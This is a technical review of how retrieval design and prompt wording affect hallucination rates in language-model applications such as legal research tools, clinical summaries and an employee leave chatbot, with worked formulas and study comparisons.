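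Thinking, the models' built-in chain-of-thought, had mixed effects. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no thinking, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The low setting therefore removed more than a third of the hallucinations, while search removed none in this domain. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models did about equally badly on average across the four domains. Fan and colleagues point out that models that think more also write longer answers with more claims and references, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

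### Legal and clinical products

*Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) is the best-known attempt to measure the error rates of finished products. It examined three commercial legal research tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers registered their method in advance and put the same set of just over 200 legal questions to each tool and to GPT-4 without retrieval. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it.

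Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Lexis+ AI also answered 65% of the questions accurately, whereas Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of them, so its hallucination rate was low largely because it often didn't answer.

The researchers tested the products in 2024, so neither those versions nor GPT-4 is a fair guide to what a law firm can buy now. The comparison is also less controlled than the one in HalluHard. The vendors' tools may have used models other than the GPT-4 baseline, so we can't attribute the whole difference to retrieval. The question set is still useful. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from it, and more than a year later they found unsupported claims at a rate of 33% to 36% with web search. This suggests that the questions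 remain difficult, but it doesn't show a lack of progress, because they counted single claims rather than whole responses and used the open web rather than a legal database.

The newest figures for deployed tools come from a 2026 hospital study by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues. They evaluated a tool from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, that summarizes patients' charts. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a company blog's account of the study, the tool wrote 706 summaries in a seven-hospital system. An automatic detector split 671 of them into 40,452 small factual statements and flagged 11.79% as hallucinations, or about seven of the roughly 60 statements in an average summary. The detector had agreed with physicians on 96.95% of statements, but in a validation set of only five summaries.

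The tool used an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which seems a bit harsh, since much of a long chart has no bearing on the current stay. But choosing the notes is the retrieval step of this application, and the 11.79% leaves out any harm done by choosing badly, such as omitting an allergy, because an omission is not a false statement. The choice of notes may also partly explain why results varied so much between attempts. When the tool summarized the same case again, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning.

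Two smaller pilots had physicians judge the output. At NYU Langone Health, a tool built into Epic's software drafted hospital-stay summaries for 100 general medicine admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents changed a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written ones, yet the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. Automation bias is the tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes. If residents were less careful with text that read well, the amount of editing is a poor measure of quality, and builders who count drafts "accepted without changes" as successes may be missing errors.

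In Stanford's ten-week pilot, eleven hospital physicians used summaries written by an agent system running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports a low potential for harm. This more favorable result doesn't contradict the other two studies, because a summary can contain several errors that would never change a patient's treatment, or a single one that would. Errors that would change treatment matter more to a hospital, and an average hallucination rate doesn't count them separately.

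### When retrieval makes the answer worse

These comparisons all measure how many errors remain after retrieval. Retrieval can also add errors, because a model given retrieved text may give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have declined. Joren and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 452 questions from FreshQA, which requires up-to-date facts, and 500 each from HotpotQA and Musique, which require combining several facts. They gave the models up to 6,000 tokens of retrieved text and sorted the answers into correct, wrong and declined.

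With retrieval, the share of questions that the models declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini probably declined every question because of the prompt's wording, so its drop overstates the effect of retrieval. Overall accuracy also rose, so the models correctly answered many of the questions they no longer declined. But when the context was insufficient, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, and Gemma 27B, the smallest, had the most trouble avoiding this. Insufficient context was common, and the passages supplied with Musique were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

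So retrieval can raise the rate of wrong answers if the search is poor enough. How poor depends on how often the model would have been wrong on its own. Call that rate u, and keep s for the share of questions with sufficient context and h1 and h0 for the error rates with and without it. Retrieval lowers the rate of wrong answers only if

**s > (h0 − u) / (h0 − h1)**

Take the earlier example, with h1 = 5% and h0 = 50%. A model that guesses freely and is wrong 40% of the time without documents makes fewer errors with retrieval once the search succeeds on more than about 22% of questions. For a cautious model that mostly declines to answer and is wrong only 10% of the time, the threshold is about 89%. The cautious model may still be better off with retrieval because it will answer far more questions correctly, but its builder should expect more wrong answers too. A model that had a low error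 rate in tests without documents may not have as low a rate with them.

Joren and colleagues suggest that a useless passage makes a model more willing to answer because any context at all may increase its confidence. Fan and colleagues found a possibly related effect in an experiment without retrieval. They asked models short questions about obscure but real artworks and papers, and about made-up ones. The models were more likely to decline questions about the made-up ones and to guess about the obscure ones, perhaps because a name they half recognize makes a guess seem worthwhile. A passage on the right topic that lacks the answer may have much the same effect.

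Later work has found the problem in newer models. In February 2026, researchers asked models including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News reports. They wrote 150 new questions a day for two weeks, in six languages, and every model could search the web. Retrieving a document without the necessary facts made a wrong answer more likely, according to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. This supports the general finding but doesn't strictly replicate it, because the questions for which search fails may simply be harder.

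*SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Models such as GPT-4.1 had an accuracy close to zero on the hardest subset. The researchers chose that subset because such models failed on it, so the score can't be used to estimate how often search fails in ordinary use. It does show that enough such questions exist to fill a benchmark.

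Joren and colleagues found that the models they tested answered a good share of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient, in some cases by filling a gap in the passages from memory. They therefore thought it too blunt to check the context and decline whenever it is insufficient.

They instead combined a small model's yes-or-no label for whether the context was sufficient with the answering model's own estimate of the chance that its answer was right. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, turned these two signals into an estimated probability that the answer was wrong. The application answers only if that probability is below a threshold, which the builder can set low for medical advice and higher for brainstorming.

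When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the HotpotQA questions, adding the label raised accuracy on those questions by more than 5% compared with using the model's confidence alone. Gemma 27B gained more than 10% on the same dataset at the strictest settings. On Musique, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the label did not improve accuracy. The method can only choose which answers to show, so it needs a model that gets a reasonable number of them right.

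Training the model to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues replaced some answers in the training data with "I don't know" and retrained open-weight models on the result. The retrained models often gave more correct answers but still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

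## Which choices in the retrieval pipeline matter most?

In published tests, chunk size and reranking affect search results most reliably. The amount of misleading text in those results then strongly affects how the model uses them. Hybrid search, query rewriting and model-written context for each chunk help with some collections but make no difference or do some harm with others.

This ranking is tentative because most of the studies evaluate only the search results, not the model's answers. Better search raises s, the chance that the model gets sufficient context, but in the earlier worked example, raising s by ten percentage points prevented only four or five wrong answers per hundred questions.

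The studies mostly use two scores. Recall@k is the share of questions for which the right chunk is among the first k results. NDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results.

### Chunk size, overlap and boundaries

A chunk has to be large enough to hold the answer and small enough for its embedding to reflect that answer. Each chunk has only one embedding, so a chunk that covers parental leave, sick leave and jury duty may not closely match a question about any one of them.

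In *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval*, Bhat, Rudat and colleagues (2025) tested chunk sizes from 64 to 1,024 tokens on six question sets. With the Snowflake embedding model, recall@1 on TechQA, a set of technical support questions, rose from 4.5% with the smallest chunks to 71.5% with the largest. On SQuAD, a set of short factual questions about Wikipedia articles, it fell from 60.9% to 42.9%.

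The length of the answers probably explains much of this. They average 47 tokens in TechQA and 4 in SQuAD. If an answer of a tokens starts at a random point in a document, the chance that it falls entirely within one chunk of c tokens is

**(c − a + 1) / c**

A 47-token answer has a 28% chance of falling entirely within one chunk when chunks are 64 tokens long, and a 96% chance when they are 1,024 tokens long. The 64-token chunks would have split most of TechQA's answers before any search took place.

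A 1,024-token chunk also contains 16 times as much text as a 64-token one, so comparing the top result of each is a little unfair. But the pattern holds when the amounts of text are similar. On TechQA, five 64-token chunks included the answer 14.2% of the time, while one 256-token chunk included it 42.8% of the time. On SQuAD, the figures were 85.0% and 53.9%.

The best chunk size also depends on the embedding model. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it was 512 tokens for Stella and 1,024 for Snowflake. No single size will be best for every question about a staff handbook, since "how many weeks?" has a one-line answer and "how do I apply?" may need half a page.

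Overlap means repeating the end of one chunk at the start of the next. With an overlap of 32 tokens, any passage of up to 32 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk. Overlap also makes the index larger. Repeating a fraction r of each chunk multiplies the number of chunks by 1/(1 − r), which is 1.25 for an overlap of 20%.

The evidence on chunk overlap is mixed. Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found no measurable gain from overlaps of 10–20%. They attribute this partly to chunking that respects sentences, which leaves little for an overlap to repair. *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025) found neutral to negative effects on chemistry documents, while *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that a 32-token overlap raised recall@5 from about 0.87 to 0.90 on Indian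 government regulations. A builder who cuts between sentences can probably start without overlap.

Where documents are split into chunks seems to matter more. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026) compared fixed-size chunks with chunks of the same average length that followed the document's sections. It used 951 questions about 200 Wikipedia articles and 4,303 questions about research papers. It scored retrieval with a version of NDCG@10 that credits a chunk only for evidence that higher-ranked chunks haven't already covered.

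| What the index contains | Wikipedia articles | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size chunks | 0.362 | 0.098 |
| Fixed-size chunks with model-written context | 0.391 | 0.114 |
| Chunks that follow sections | 0.403 | 0.117 |
| The same, with headings from another document | 0.403 | 0.109 |
| The same, with their own headings | 0.413 | 0.125 |
| The same, with their own headings, plus a reranker | 0.474 | 0.165 |

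The fourth row is a control in which chunks were given headings from the wrong document. Adding any text to a chunk changes its embedding, so headings could have improved results regardless of their content. The wrong headings gave no benefit, which shows that the content of the right ones helps.

In this experiment, a language model read each document without its headings and divided it into sections. Using the original headings instead added another 0.013 on Wikipedia and made no difference on the research papers.

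Other studies also favor simple methods that follow the text's own structure. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, found that paragraphs and fixed-size chunks beat LLM-chosen chunks when the task was to find the right document in a collection. LLM-chosen chunks did better when the task was to find a passage within a single long book. With one embedding model, a method in which an LLM looks for changes of topic scored 0.564, against 0.457 for paragraphs. But that method processed only about one document per second, compared with 1,854 for splitting at paragraphs. Searching a shared drive with thousands of files is more like the first task, and searching a single long handbook is more like the second.

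*Optimizing RAG Pipelines for Arabic* (Alsubhi, Alahmadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that chunks that keep sentences whole clearly outperformed fixed-size chunks, with an average score of 74.8 against 69.4, but nearly all of that lead comes from one of six datasets. On that dataset, sentence chunks scored 80.5 and every other method scored about 50. Without it, the averages are 73.6 and 73.2. The 80.5 is also hard to reconcile with the study's later experiments, where sentence chunks never scored above 62 on the same dataset.

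### Adding context to chunks before indexing

A chunk can lose its meaning when it is separated from its document. Leung and colleagues' system, for example, missed a passage about typhoons because the passage said "the country" instead of "the Philippines". Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (September 2024) proposes giving an LLM the whole document and one chunk, and asking it for a short note that places the chunk in the document. The software adds this note, usually 50–100 tokens, to the front of the chunk before indexing it. A sentence about "the company's revenue" then comes with the name of the company and the quarter.

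Anthropic measured how often the search failed to include a relevant document in the top 20 chunks. Embedding each chunk with its note cut the average failure rate from 5.7% to 3.7%. Also matching words in the annotated chunks cut it to 2.9%, and adding a reranker cut it to 1.9%, which is 67% below the original rate.

The 67% is a drop in retrieval failures, but people often misquote it. The headline of Maginative's *Anthropic's “Contextual Retrieval” Technique Enhances RAG Accuracy by 67%* presents it as a gain in accuracy, although the article itself describes it correctly. It doesn't imply a 67% gain in accuracy or a 67% fall in hallucinations. If we treat a successful search as sufficient context, s rose from 94.3% to 98.1%. With h1 at 5% and h0 at 50%, the rate of wrong answers would fall from 7.6% to 5.9%, a drop of less than a quarter. The 67% also includes the contributions of keyword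 search and the reranker.

These are 2024 results from a company's internal tests, and later comparisons have been less favorable. In the table above, adding notes to fixed-size chunks helped, but less than cutting the same text at section boundaries. Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, compared eight chunking methods on collections of up to six million documents. They tested notes for each chunk on no more than one million documents because of the cost, and found that the notes rarely gave a significant improvement over simpler methods. Putting the document's title in front of each chunk was competitive in most settings and cost almost nothing.

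That comparison may understate the benefit of the notes, because Caspari and colleagues counted any chunk from the right document as correct, whereas a chatbot has to find the right chunk. Kuehlkamp and colleagues did score the evidence itself, but they added notes only to fixed-size chunks, so we can't tell from their results whether notes would help chunks that already follow section boundaries.

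Anthropic put the cost of generating the notes at $1.02 per million tokens of documents, assuming each document is cached rather than sent again for every chunk. Caspari and colleagues estimated $9.60–14.73 for 10,000 documents with an open-weight model. Time may be the bigger obstacle, because at 100 generated tokens per second they could process 0.26 documents per second, or a million documents in about 45 days. The notes also take up room in the prompt. When Kuehlkamp and colleagues counted only the first 512 tokens of results, fixed-size chunks scored lower with notes than without them. A builder can avoid this by using the notes for search and giving the model only the original text.

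Late chunking adds context with less computation. The embedding model reads the whole document first, and the software then averages its output over the words in each chunk. Zhou and colleagues found that this usually helped find the right document in a collection, but it lowered the average score for all four embedding models, by 4% to 53%, when the search was within a single book. They suggest that the shared context makes a document's chunks look alike.

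### Dense, sparse and hybrid search

Dense search compares embeddings, so it can match "time off for a new baby" to a passage on parental leave. But it can miss exact terms. In Anthropic's example, a search for "Error code TS-999" may return pages about error codes in general.

Sparse search matches the words themselves. The usual formula, BM25, appears in Sunil and colleagues' survey in this form, for a question x and a chunk d:

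**score(x, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t,d)(K + 1) / [f(t,d) + K(1 − b + b·|d|/avgdl)]**

The sum covers the words t that appear in both the query and the chunk. IDF(t) is larger for rarer words, f(t,d) is how often the word appears in the chunk, |d| is the chunk's length, avgdl is the average chunk length, and K and b are settings. The formula limits the effect of repetition. In a chunk of average length with K = 1.2, ten mentions of a word count only about twice as much as one. "TS-999" has a high IDF, so the page containing it ranks first, but a page that says "fault" instead of "error" gets no score for that word.

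Hybrid search runs both and merges the results. The two kinds of score are on different scales, so a common method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only the positions:

**score(d) = Σ 1/(60 + rank)**

A chunk ranked 1st by one search and 10th by the other scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. A chunk ranked 3rd by both scores 2/63 = 0.0317, so it ranks higher. Adding 60 to each rank makes the top positions nearly equal in value, so agreement between the searches counts for more than a single first place. Without the 60, the first chunk would rank higher, with a score of 1.1 against 0.67.

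Favoring results that both searches return can defeat the purpose of adding keyword search. A page that BM25 ranks first but dense search misses scores 1/61 = 0.0164, which is less than the 2/110 = 0.0182 for a page that both searches rank 50th. The page about TS-999 could therefore rank below dozens of mediocre results unless the builder shortens the two lists, gives BM25 more weight or puts a reranker after the merge.

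Anthropic found that adding BM25, a keyword search method, to embedding search improved results. *Reconstructing Context* (2025) found that giving the two searches equal weight lowered retrieval scores, so the weights need testing on real questions. This hybrid search takes little extra compute because the keyword index needs no LLM, and it makes most sense where employees search for form numbers, product codes or names.

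### Query rewriting and reranking

Rewriting a question before the search adds an LLM call and a short delay, but it is hard to avoid when users ask follow-up questions. Multi-query expansion extends this by generating several paraphrases, searching with each and merging the results.

Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that query expansion made the results worse. When they had GPT-4o-mini write three paraphrases of each biomedical question, the relevance score for the retrieved chunks fell from 0.809 with ordinary dense search to 0.671, and the score for coverage of the needed information fell from 0.887 to 0.839. Bal and Puhan think the questions were already specific, so the paraphrases mostly brought in neighboring topics.

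Their merging method may be partly responsible. They ranked each chunk by how many of the three searches had found it and broke ties by document ID, which is unrelated to relevance. With only three possible counts, many chunks must have tied. Reciprocal rank fusion would have used each chunk's position in the search results, which this method ignores.

Reranking has the most consistent record of the optional stages. An embedding model encodes each chunk before the question is known, whereas a reranker processes the question and chunk together, so it can detect that a passage about notice periods mentions parental leave but doesn't give its length. The reranker has to run once for every candidate while the user waits, so systems rerank only a shortlist. Anthropic reduced 150 chunks to 20, and Kuehlkamp and colleagues reranked 50. A reranker can't recover a chunk that the first search left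 off the shortlist.

In tests by Kuehlkamp and colleagues, reranking raised scores by 0.04–0.06 in almost every configuration, usually more than headings and boundaries did. Alsubhi and colleagues measured the effect on answers as well, averaging four RAGAS scores: two for the retrieved passages, one for faithfulness and one for the relevance of the answer. Across six Arabic datasets, reranking raised the average from 70.99 to 74.15.

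The gain from reranking varied widely between datasets. On ARCD, a reading-comprehension set, the combined score rose from 80.29 to 86.31 and faithfulness rose by more than 15 points. On SaudiWiki, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the combined score fell from 88.31 to 87.39. Reranking has less room to improve results when the first search already works well. The faithfulness gain on ARCD is some of the more direct evidence that a retrieval choice can reduce unsupported claims, although it was scored by an automatic judge and covers only one dataset.

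### Top-k and distractors

Anthropic recommends passing 20 chunks to the model rather than 10 or 5, but its published breakdowns cover retrieval failures. Adding chunks never lowers recall, so 20 will always do at least as well as 10 or 5 on that measure.

Studies that score the model's answers find that adding retrieved text helps only up to a point. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), retrieving five chunks put the answer in the prompt most often, but the model answered better with three. Bennani and Moslonka filled the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter model with between 500 and 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Exact-match accuracy peaked at about 2,500 tokens, while abstentions fell from about 30% of questions with the least text to about 11% with the most. If accuracy and abstentions both fall beyond 2,500 tokens,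 wrong answers must be rising, at least by the strict standard of exact match.

The number of tokens is only part of the problem. A distractor is a passage that looks relevant, lacks the answer, and leads the model to a wrong one. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how distracting a passage p is for a question q by giving the model p alone and telling it to abstain if the answer isn't there:

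**DE(p) = 1 − P(model abstains | q, p)**

A score near 1 means that the model almost always answers anyway. One test question asks which movie has the song "On the Road Again", and the right answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distractor written for this question explains that many people wrongly associate the song with *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, received both the distractor and a passage with the right answer, and still chose *Smokey and the Bandit II*. A list of "common misconceptions about leave" in a handbook could mislead a model in the same way.

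Seven open-weight models lost about 6 to 11 points of accuracy when the correct passage was accompanied by one with a score above 0.8. Even the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. Adding a passage with a score below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may lose less accuracy.

Amiraz and colleagues also found that stronger search returns irrelevant passages that are more likely to mislead the model. Irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those lower down, and a reranker made the ones in the top five even more distracting. Reranking can still be worthwhile because it also moves the right passage up, but this effect is a reason to pass fewer chunks to the model afterwards.

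### Graph indexes

A graph index stores links between pieces of text. Typically, an LLM reads every chunk, lists the people, rules or products in it, and records how they are related, so the search can follow links between chunks. If an employee handbook's leave policy covers "eligible employees" and the term is defined 40 pages earlier, a link could help the search retrieve both passages. An LLM has to process the whole collection to build the graph, and process documents again when they change.

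Caspari and colleagues note that graph methods have improved retrieval in some settings, but results for a simpler, related method suggest some caution. Kuehlkamp and colleagues tested a two-stage search that picks the five most promising sections and then looks for chunks mainly inside them. It scored lower than an ordinary search of the same index, by 0.033 on Wikipedia and 0.015 on research papers.

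The loss came from the first stage, which kept a section with the evidence for only 60–68% of the Wikipedia questions and 17–20% of the questions about papers, where it had about 22,000 sections to choose from. Adding a reranker recovered most of the loss on the papers but little of it on Wikipedia. A graph search doesn't have to discard chunks this way, but any design that narrows the search early to one part of the collection can lose evidence in the same way.

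### Whole documents in the prompt

If the collection is small, a builder can skip retrieval and put all of it in the prompt. Anthropic recommended this in 2024 for anything under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, and reported that caching the repeated text cut the cost by up to 90%. Many staff handbooks would fit. Including the whole handbook prevents a search from missing the leave rule or a chunk boundary from splitting it. But the model also receives every distractor in the collection with each question, including the 2023 policy if someone has left it in the folder.

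*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the extra text hurts. The best-known earlier study, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023), reported that models answered best when the evidence was near the start or end of a long prompt and worst when it was in the middle. Accuracy also fell as prompts grew longer, but it remained unclear whether the length itself caused the drop or the misleading text that tends to come with it.

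To separate the two, Luo and colleagues took 270 questions, each answerable from one document, and added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages. In one version, the additions were on the same topic as the source but lacked the answer. In the other, they were about as long but on unrelated topics. These are the percentages of correct answers with four added documents:

| Model | Source document alone | With four unrelated documents | With four related documents |
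|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

GPT-5 mini's score fell 1.5 points with unrelated text and 5.6 points with related text. This difference was statistically significant when the tests with two and four documents were combined. Grok 4.3 showed the same pattern with four documents, but Gemini 3.5 Flash didn't.

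All the effects are small given that the additions ran to dozens of pages. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from unnecessary abstention rather than hallucination, because the prompt allowed the model to reply "Not answerable" and the judge counted that as incorrect.

Adding many more distractors can lower accuracy further. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports an artificial lookup task in which accuracy was 100% with 100 misleading entries, fell to 80% by 300, and stayed there up to 1,000. Putting everything in the prompt is a reasonable first configuration to test for a handbook, but a large archive won't fit, so a builder has to use search.

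### Five search strategies and one faithfulness score

Bal and Puhan's May 2026 study is unusual in comparing several search strategies while holding everything else constant. They split 40,181 passages from medical research abstracts into 45,491 chunks of up to 512 tokens, with a 50-token overlap, and drew 250 questions from the BioASQ benchmark. Every strategy passed ten chunks to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the answers and then judged them.

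Their hybrid search used reciprocal rank fusion with weights of 0.4 for BM25 and 0.6 for dense search. The reranker chose 10 of 30 chunks. The fifth strategy, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), picks chunks that are relevant but differ from those already chosen. The researchers also ran the system without retrieved text.

| Strategy | Precision | Recall | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
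| Dense search | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.695 |
| Hybrid search | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.696 |
| Dense search and reranker | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.701 |
| Multi-query expansion | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.897 | 0.680 |
| MMR | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.893 | 0.658 |
| No retrieved text | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.978 | 0.287 |

Precision, the share of retrieved chunks that are relevant, varied most between the five strategies, by 0.181. Recall, which is how much of the needed information the chunks contain, came next at 0.112. Answer relevancy, which is how directly the answer addresses the question, varied by only 0.043, although Bal and Puhan describe it as having the widest spread.

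The reranker had the best precision but lost some recall. Overall it performed about as well as plain dense search, averaging 0.827 over the four measures against 0.822. The 95% intervals for precision overlap (0.818–0.885 for the reranker and 0.766–0.846 for dense search), though a paired comparison might detect a difference. MMR lost the most recall, probably because it penalizes similarity between passages, and similar passages often contain complementary evidence.

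Faithfulness barely changed, ranging from 0.893 to 0.902. Bal and Puhan attribute this to their prompt, which told the model to use only the retrieved documents and to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when those documents were inadequate. They conclude that a good grounding instruction can keep answers faithful even when retrieval quality varies.

Every strategy used the same prompt, so the data can't show how much of the 0.9, if any, is due to the instruction. Several other explanations fit the flat result.

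The most serious problem is that the measure lowers the score only when a claim contradicts the retrieved text. Answers written without any retrieved text had nothing to contradict, and they scored 0.978, higher than any answer with sources. Bal and Puhan rightly call this an artifact, but the same rule applied to the other five rows. If the leave chatbot invented a rule about splitting leave into blocks, and no passage mentioned blocks, the score would not drop. The measure therefore mostly can't detect unsupported additions, which a grounding instruction is meant to prevent.

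The no-text row is also hard to reconcile with their explanation. A model that followed the instruction should have replied that the evidence was insufficient, but Bal and Puhan describe the answers as fluent, general biomedical text that missed the specific question. If that run used the same prompt, as the design implies, the model was answering from memory despite being told not to.

The strategies may also have been too similar to produce different answers. Four of the five relied entirely on the same embeddings, and even the worst strategy had a recall of 0.775, so the model usually had most of what it needed. Because GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers, it may have missed the same kinds of mistakes under every strategy. No measure compared the final answers with the reference answers, so the rate of factual errors could have changed without affecting the scores in the table.

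A proper test would run each strategy with and without the grounding instruction, count unsupported claims as well as contradictions, and use a different model as judge. If the instruction keeps faithfulness similar across strategies, removing it should reduce faithfulness most where the search is worst.

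## How much does the wording of the prompt change the error rate?

In the most favorable experiments, adding one caution to the prompt removed between a third and nearly nine-tenths of one kind of error. Those experiments did not use retrieval, and the same wording can work well with one model and hardly at all with another. Wording is easy to change, so it is worth testing early, but a sentence that helped in one application may not help in another.

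### The parts of a template

Here are a bare template and a full one for the leave chatbot, in the order in which the model would receive the text:

| Part | Bare template | Full template |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | "Answer the question using these passages." | "Answer the employee's question using only the passages below, not anything you know from elsewhere." |
| Abstention | None | "If they don't contain the answer, reply 'I could not find this in the handbook.' If they answer only part of the question, answer that part and say what is missing." |
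| False premises | None | "The question may contain mistakes. Check its claims against the passages." |
| Conflicts | None | "If passages disagree, follow the one now in force. If you can't tell which that is, say so." |
| Passages | Text only | Text, with section number, start date and, for old rules, end date |
| Question | The employee's question | The employee's question |
| Quotation | None | "First copy the sentences that answer the question, word for word, with their passage numbers. Then answer from those sentences." |

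A grounding instruction tells the model which source to use when its memory and the passages differ. Bal and Puhan never ran a prompt without their grounding instruction, so Ahmed and colleagues provide better evidence that such an instruction changes behavior. When given outdated documents, their models abandoned about twice as many correct answers if the prompt told them to follow the documents. The models largely followed the instruction, which was a mistake because the documents were wrong. A grounding instruction also loses the correct answers a model could have given from memory when the search fails.

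Telling the model that it may abstain gives it a valid reply when the passages lack the answer. If the prompt also specifies the exact words of that reply, software can count the abstentions. Models vary widely in how often they abstain when permitted. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question that Joren and colleagues gave it without documents, probably because of how they worded the prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, although the prompt urged it to be very careful and said that some questions might have no correct option.

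A prompt instruction for handling conflicting passages can work only if the passages show which one is current. The outdated-document experiments suggest that this takes an explicit end date for the old rule. Most of the work is therefore in maintaining the documents, since somebody has to record the end dates.

Asking for quotations before the answer should make the model find its evidence first, instead of looking for a justification afterwards. Ordinary software can then easily check that the quoted words appear in the passage. However, the reply is longer and takes more time. Asking only for citations is weaker. Every HalluHard question included this request, and the models still often cited real sources that didn't support their claims. Fan and colleagues didn't test the questions without the request, so its effect is unknown. A verbatim quotation is harder to get wrong, but the software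 would still accept one from the 2023 leave policy, or a genuine sentence that doesn't answer the question.

*Lost in the Middle* gives a reason to put the top-ranked passages near the start or end of a long prompt, with the question after them, and doing so adds no cost. But its findings come from old models, and the order probably matters very little with three short passages.

### A caution about false premises

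An employee might ask, "Since I get 20 weeks of leave, when do I have to give notice?" If the 20-week figure is wrong, a model that answers only the question about notice leaves the error uncorrected. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested a medical version of this problem. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, and gave them to six models (Medical Economics, *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation*, 2025). They counted a response as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. One chatbot described the nonexistent "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhea (HealthDay, 2025).

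Adding a caution to the prompt reduced the models' average hallucination rate from 66% of cases to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, had no real effect.

Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the caution as a one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate. The researchers' own summary, quoted by HealthDay, is more detailed. It describes a prompt that told the model to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. This seems to combine a restriction on sources with permission to abstain, and the results can't show which of them helped.

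Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, later ran a similar test on GPT-5. The model adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs without a mitigation prompt and in 7.67% with one. Its error rate was higher than GPT-4o's without the prompt but much lower with it. Newer models may be better at following such an instruction even when they are no less likely to accept invented details by default, but two models, both since replaced, are weak evidence for a trend.

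The models in these tests had no documents to check the invented details against. A leave chatbot does, so the cautionary wording might work better there, or it might add less because the right figure is already in the prompt. All 300 cases also contained an invented detail, so there was no way to measure false alarms, and a model that questioned every medical term, real or not, would have had a perfect score.

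### Rewriting the prompt for clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted both what GPT-4 invented and what it left out when writing notes from primary care consultations. Each of their 18 experiments used 25 consultation transcripts, and they changed the prompt or the workflow between experiments. GPT-4 received the whole transcript, so there was no retrieval. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

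Over all the experiments, 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were hallucinations, and the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Two rounds of rewriting brought these changes, in errors per 25 notes:

| Prompts | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text notes, earlier to later prompt | 4 to 1 (major only) | 24 to 10 | 114 to 74 |
| Notes in a fixed data format, earlier to later prompt | 4 to 3 (all) | 61 to 0 | 130 to 54 |

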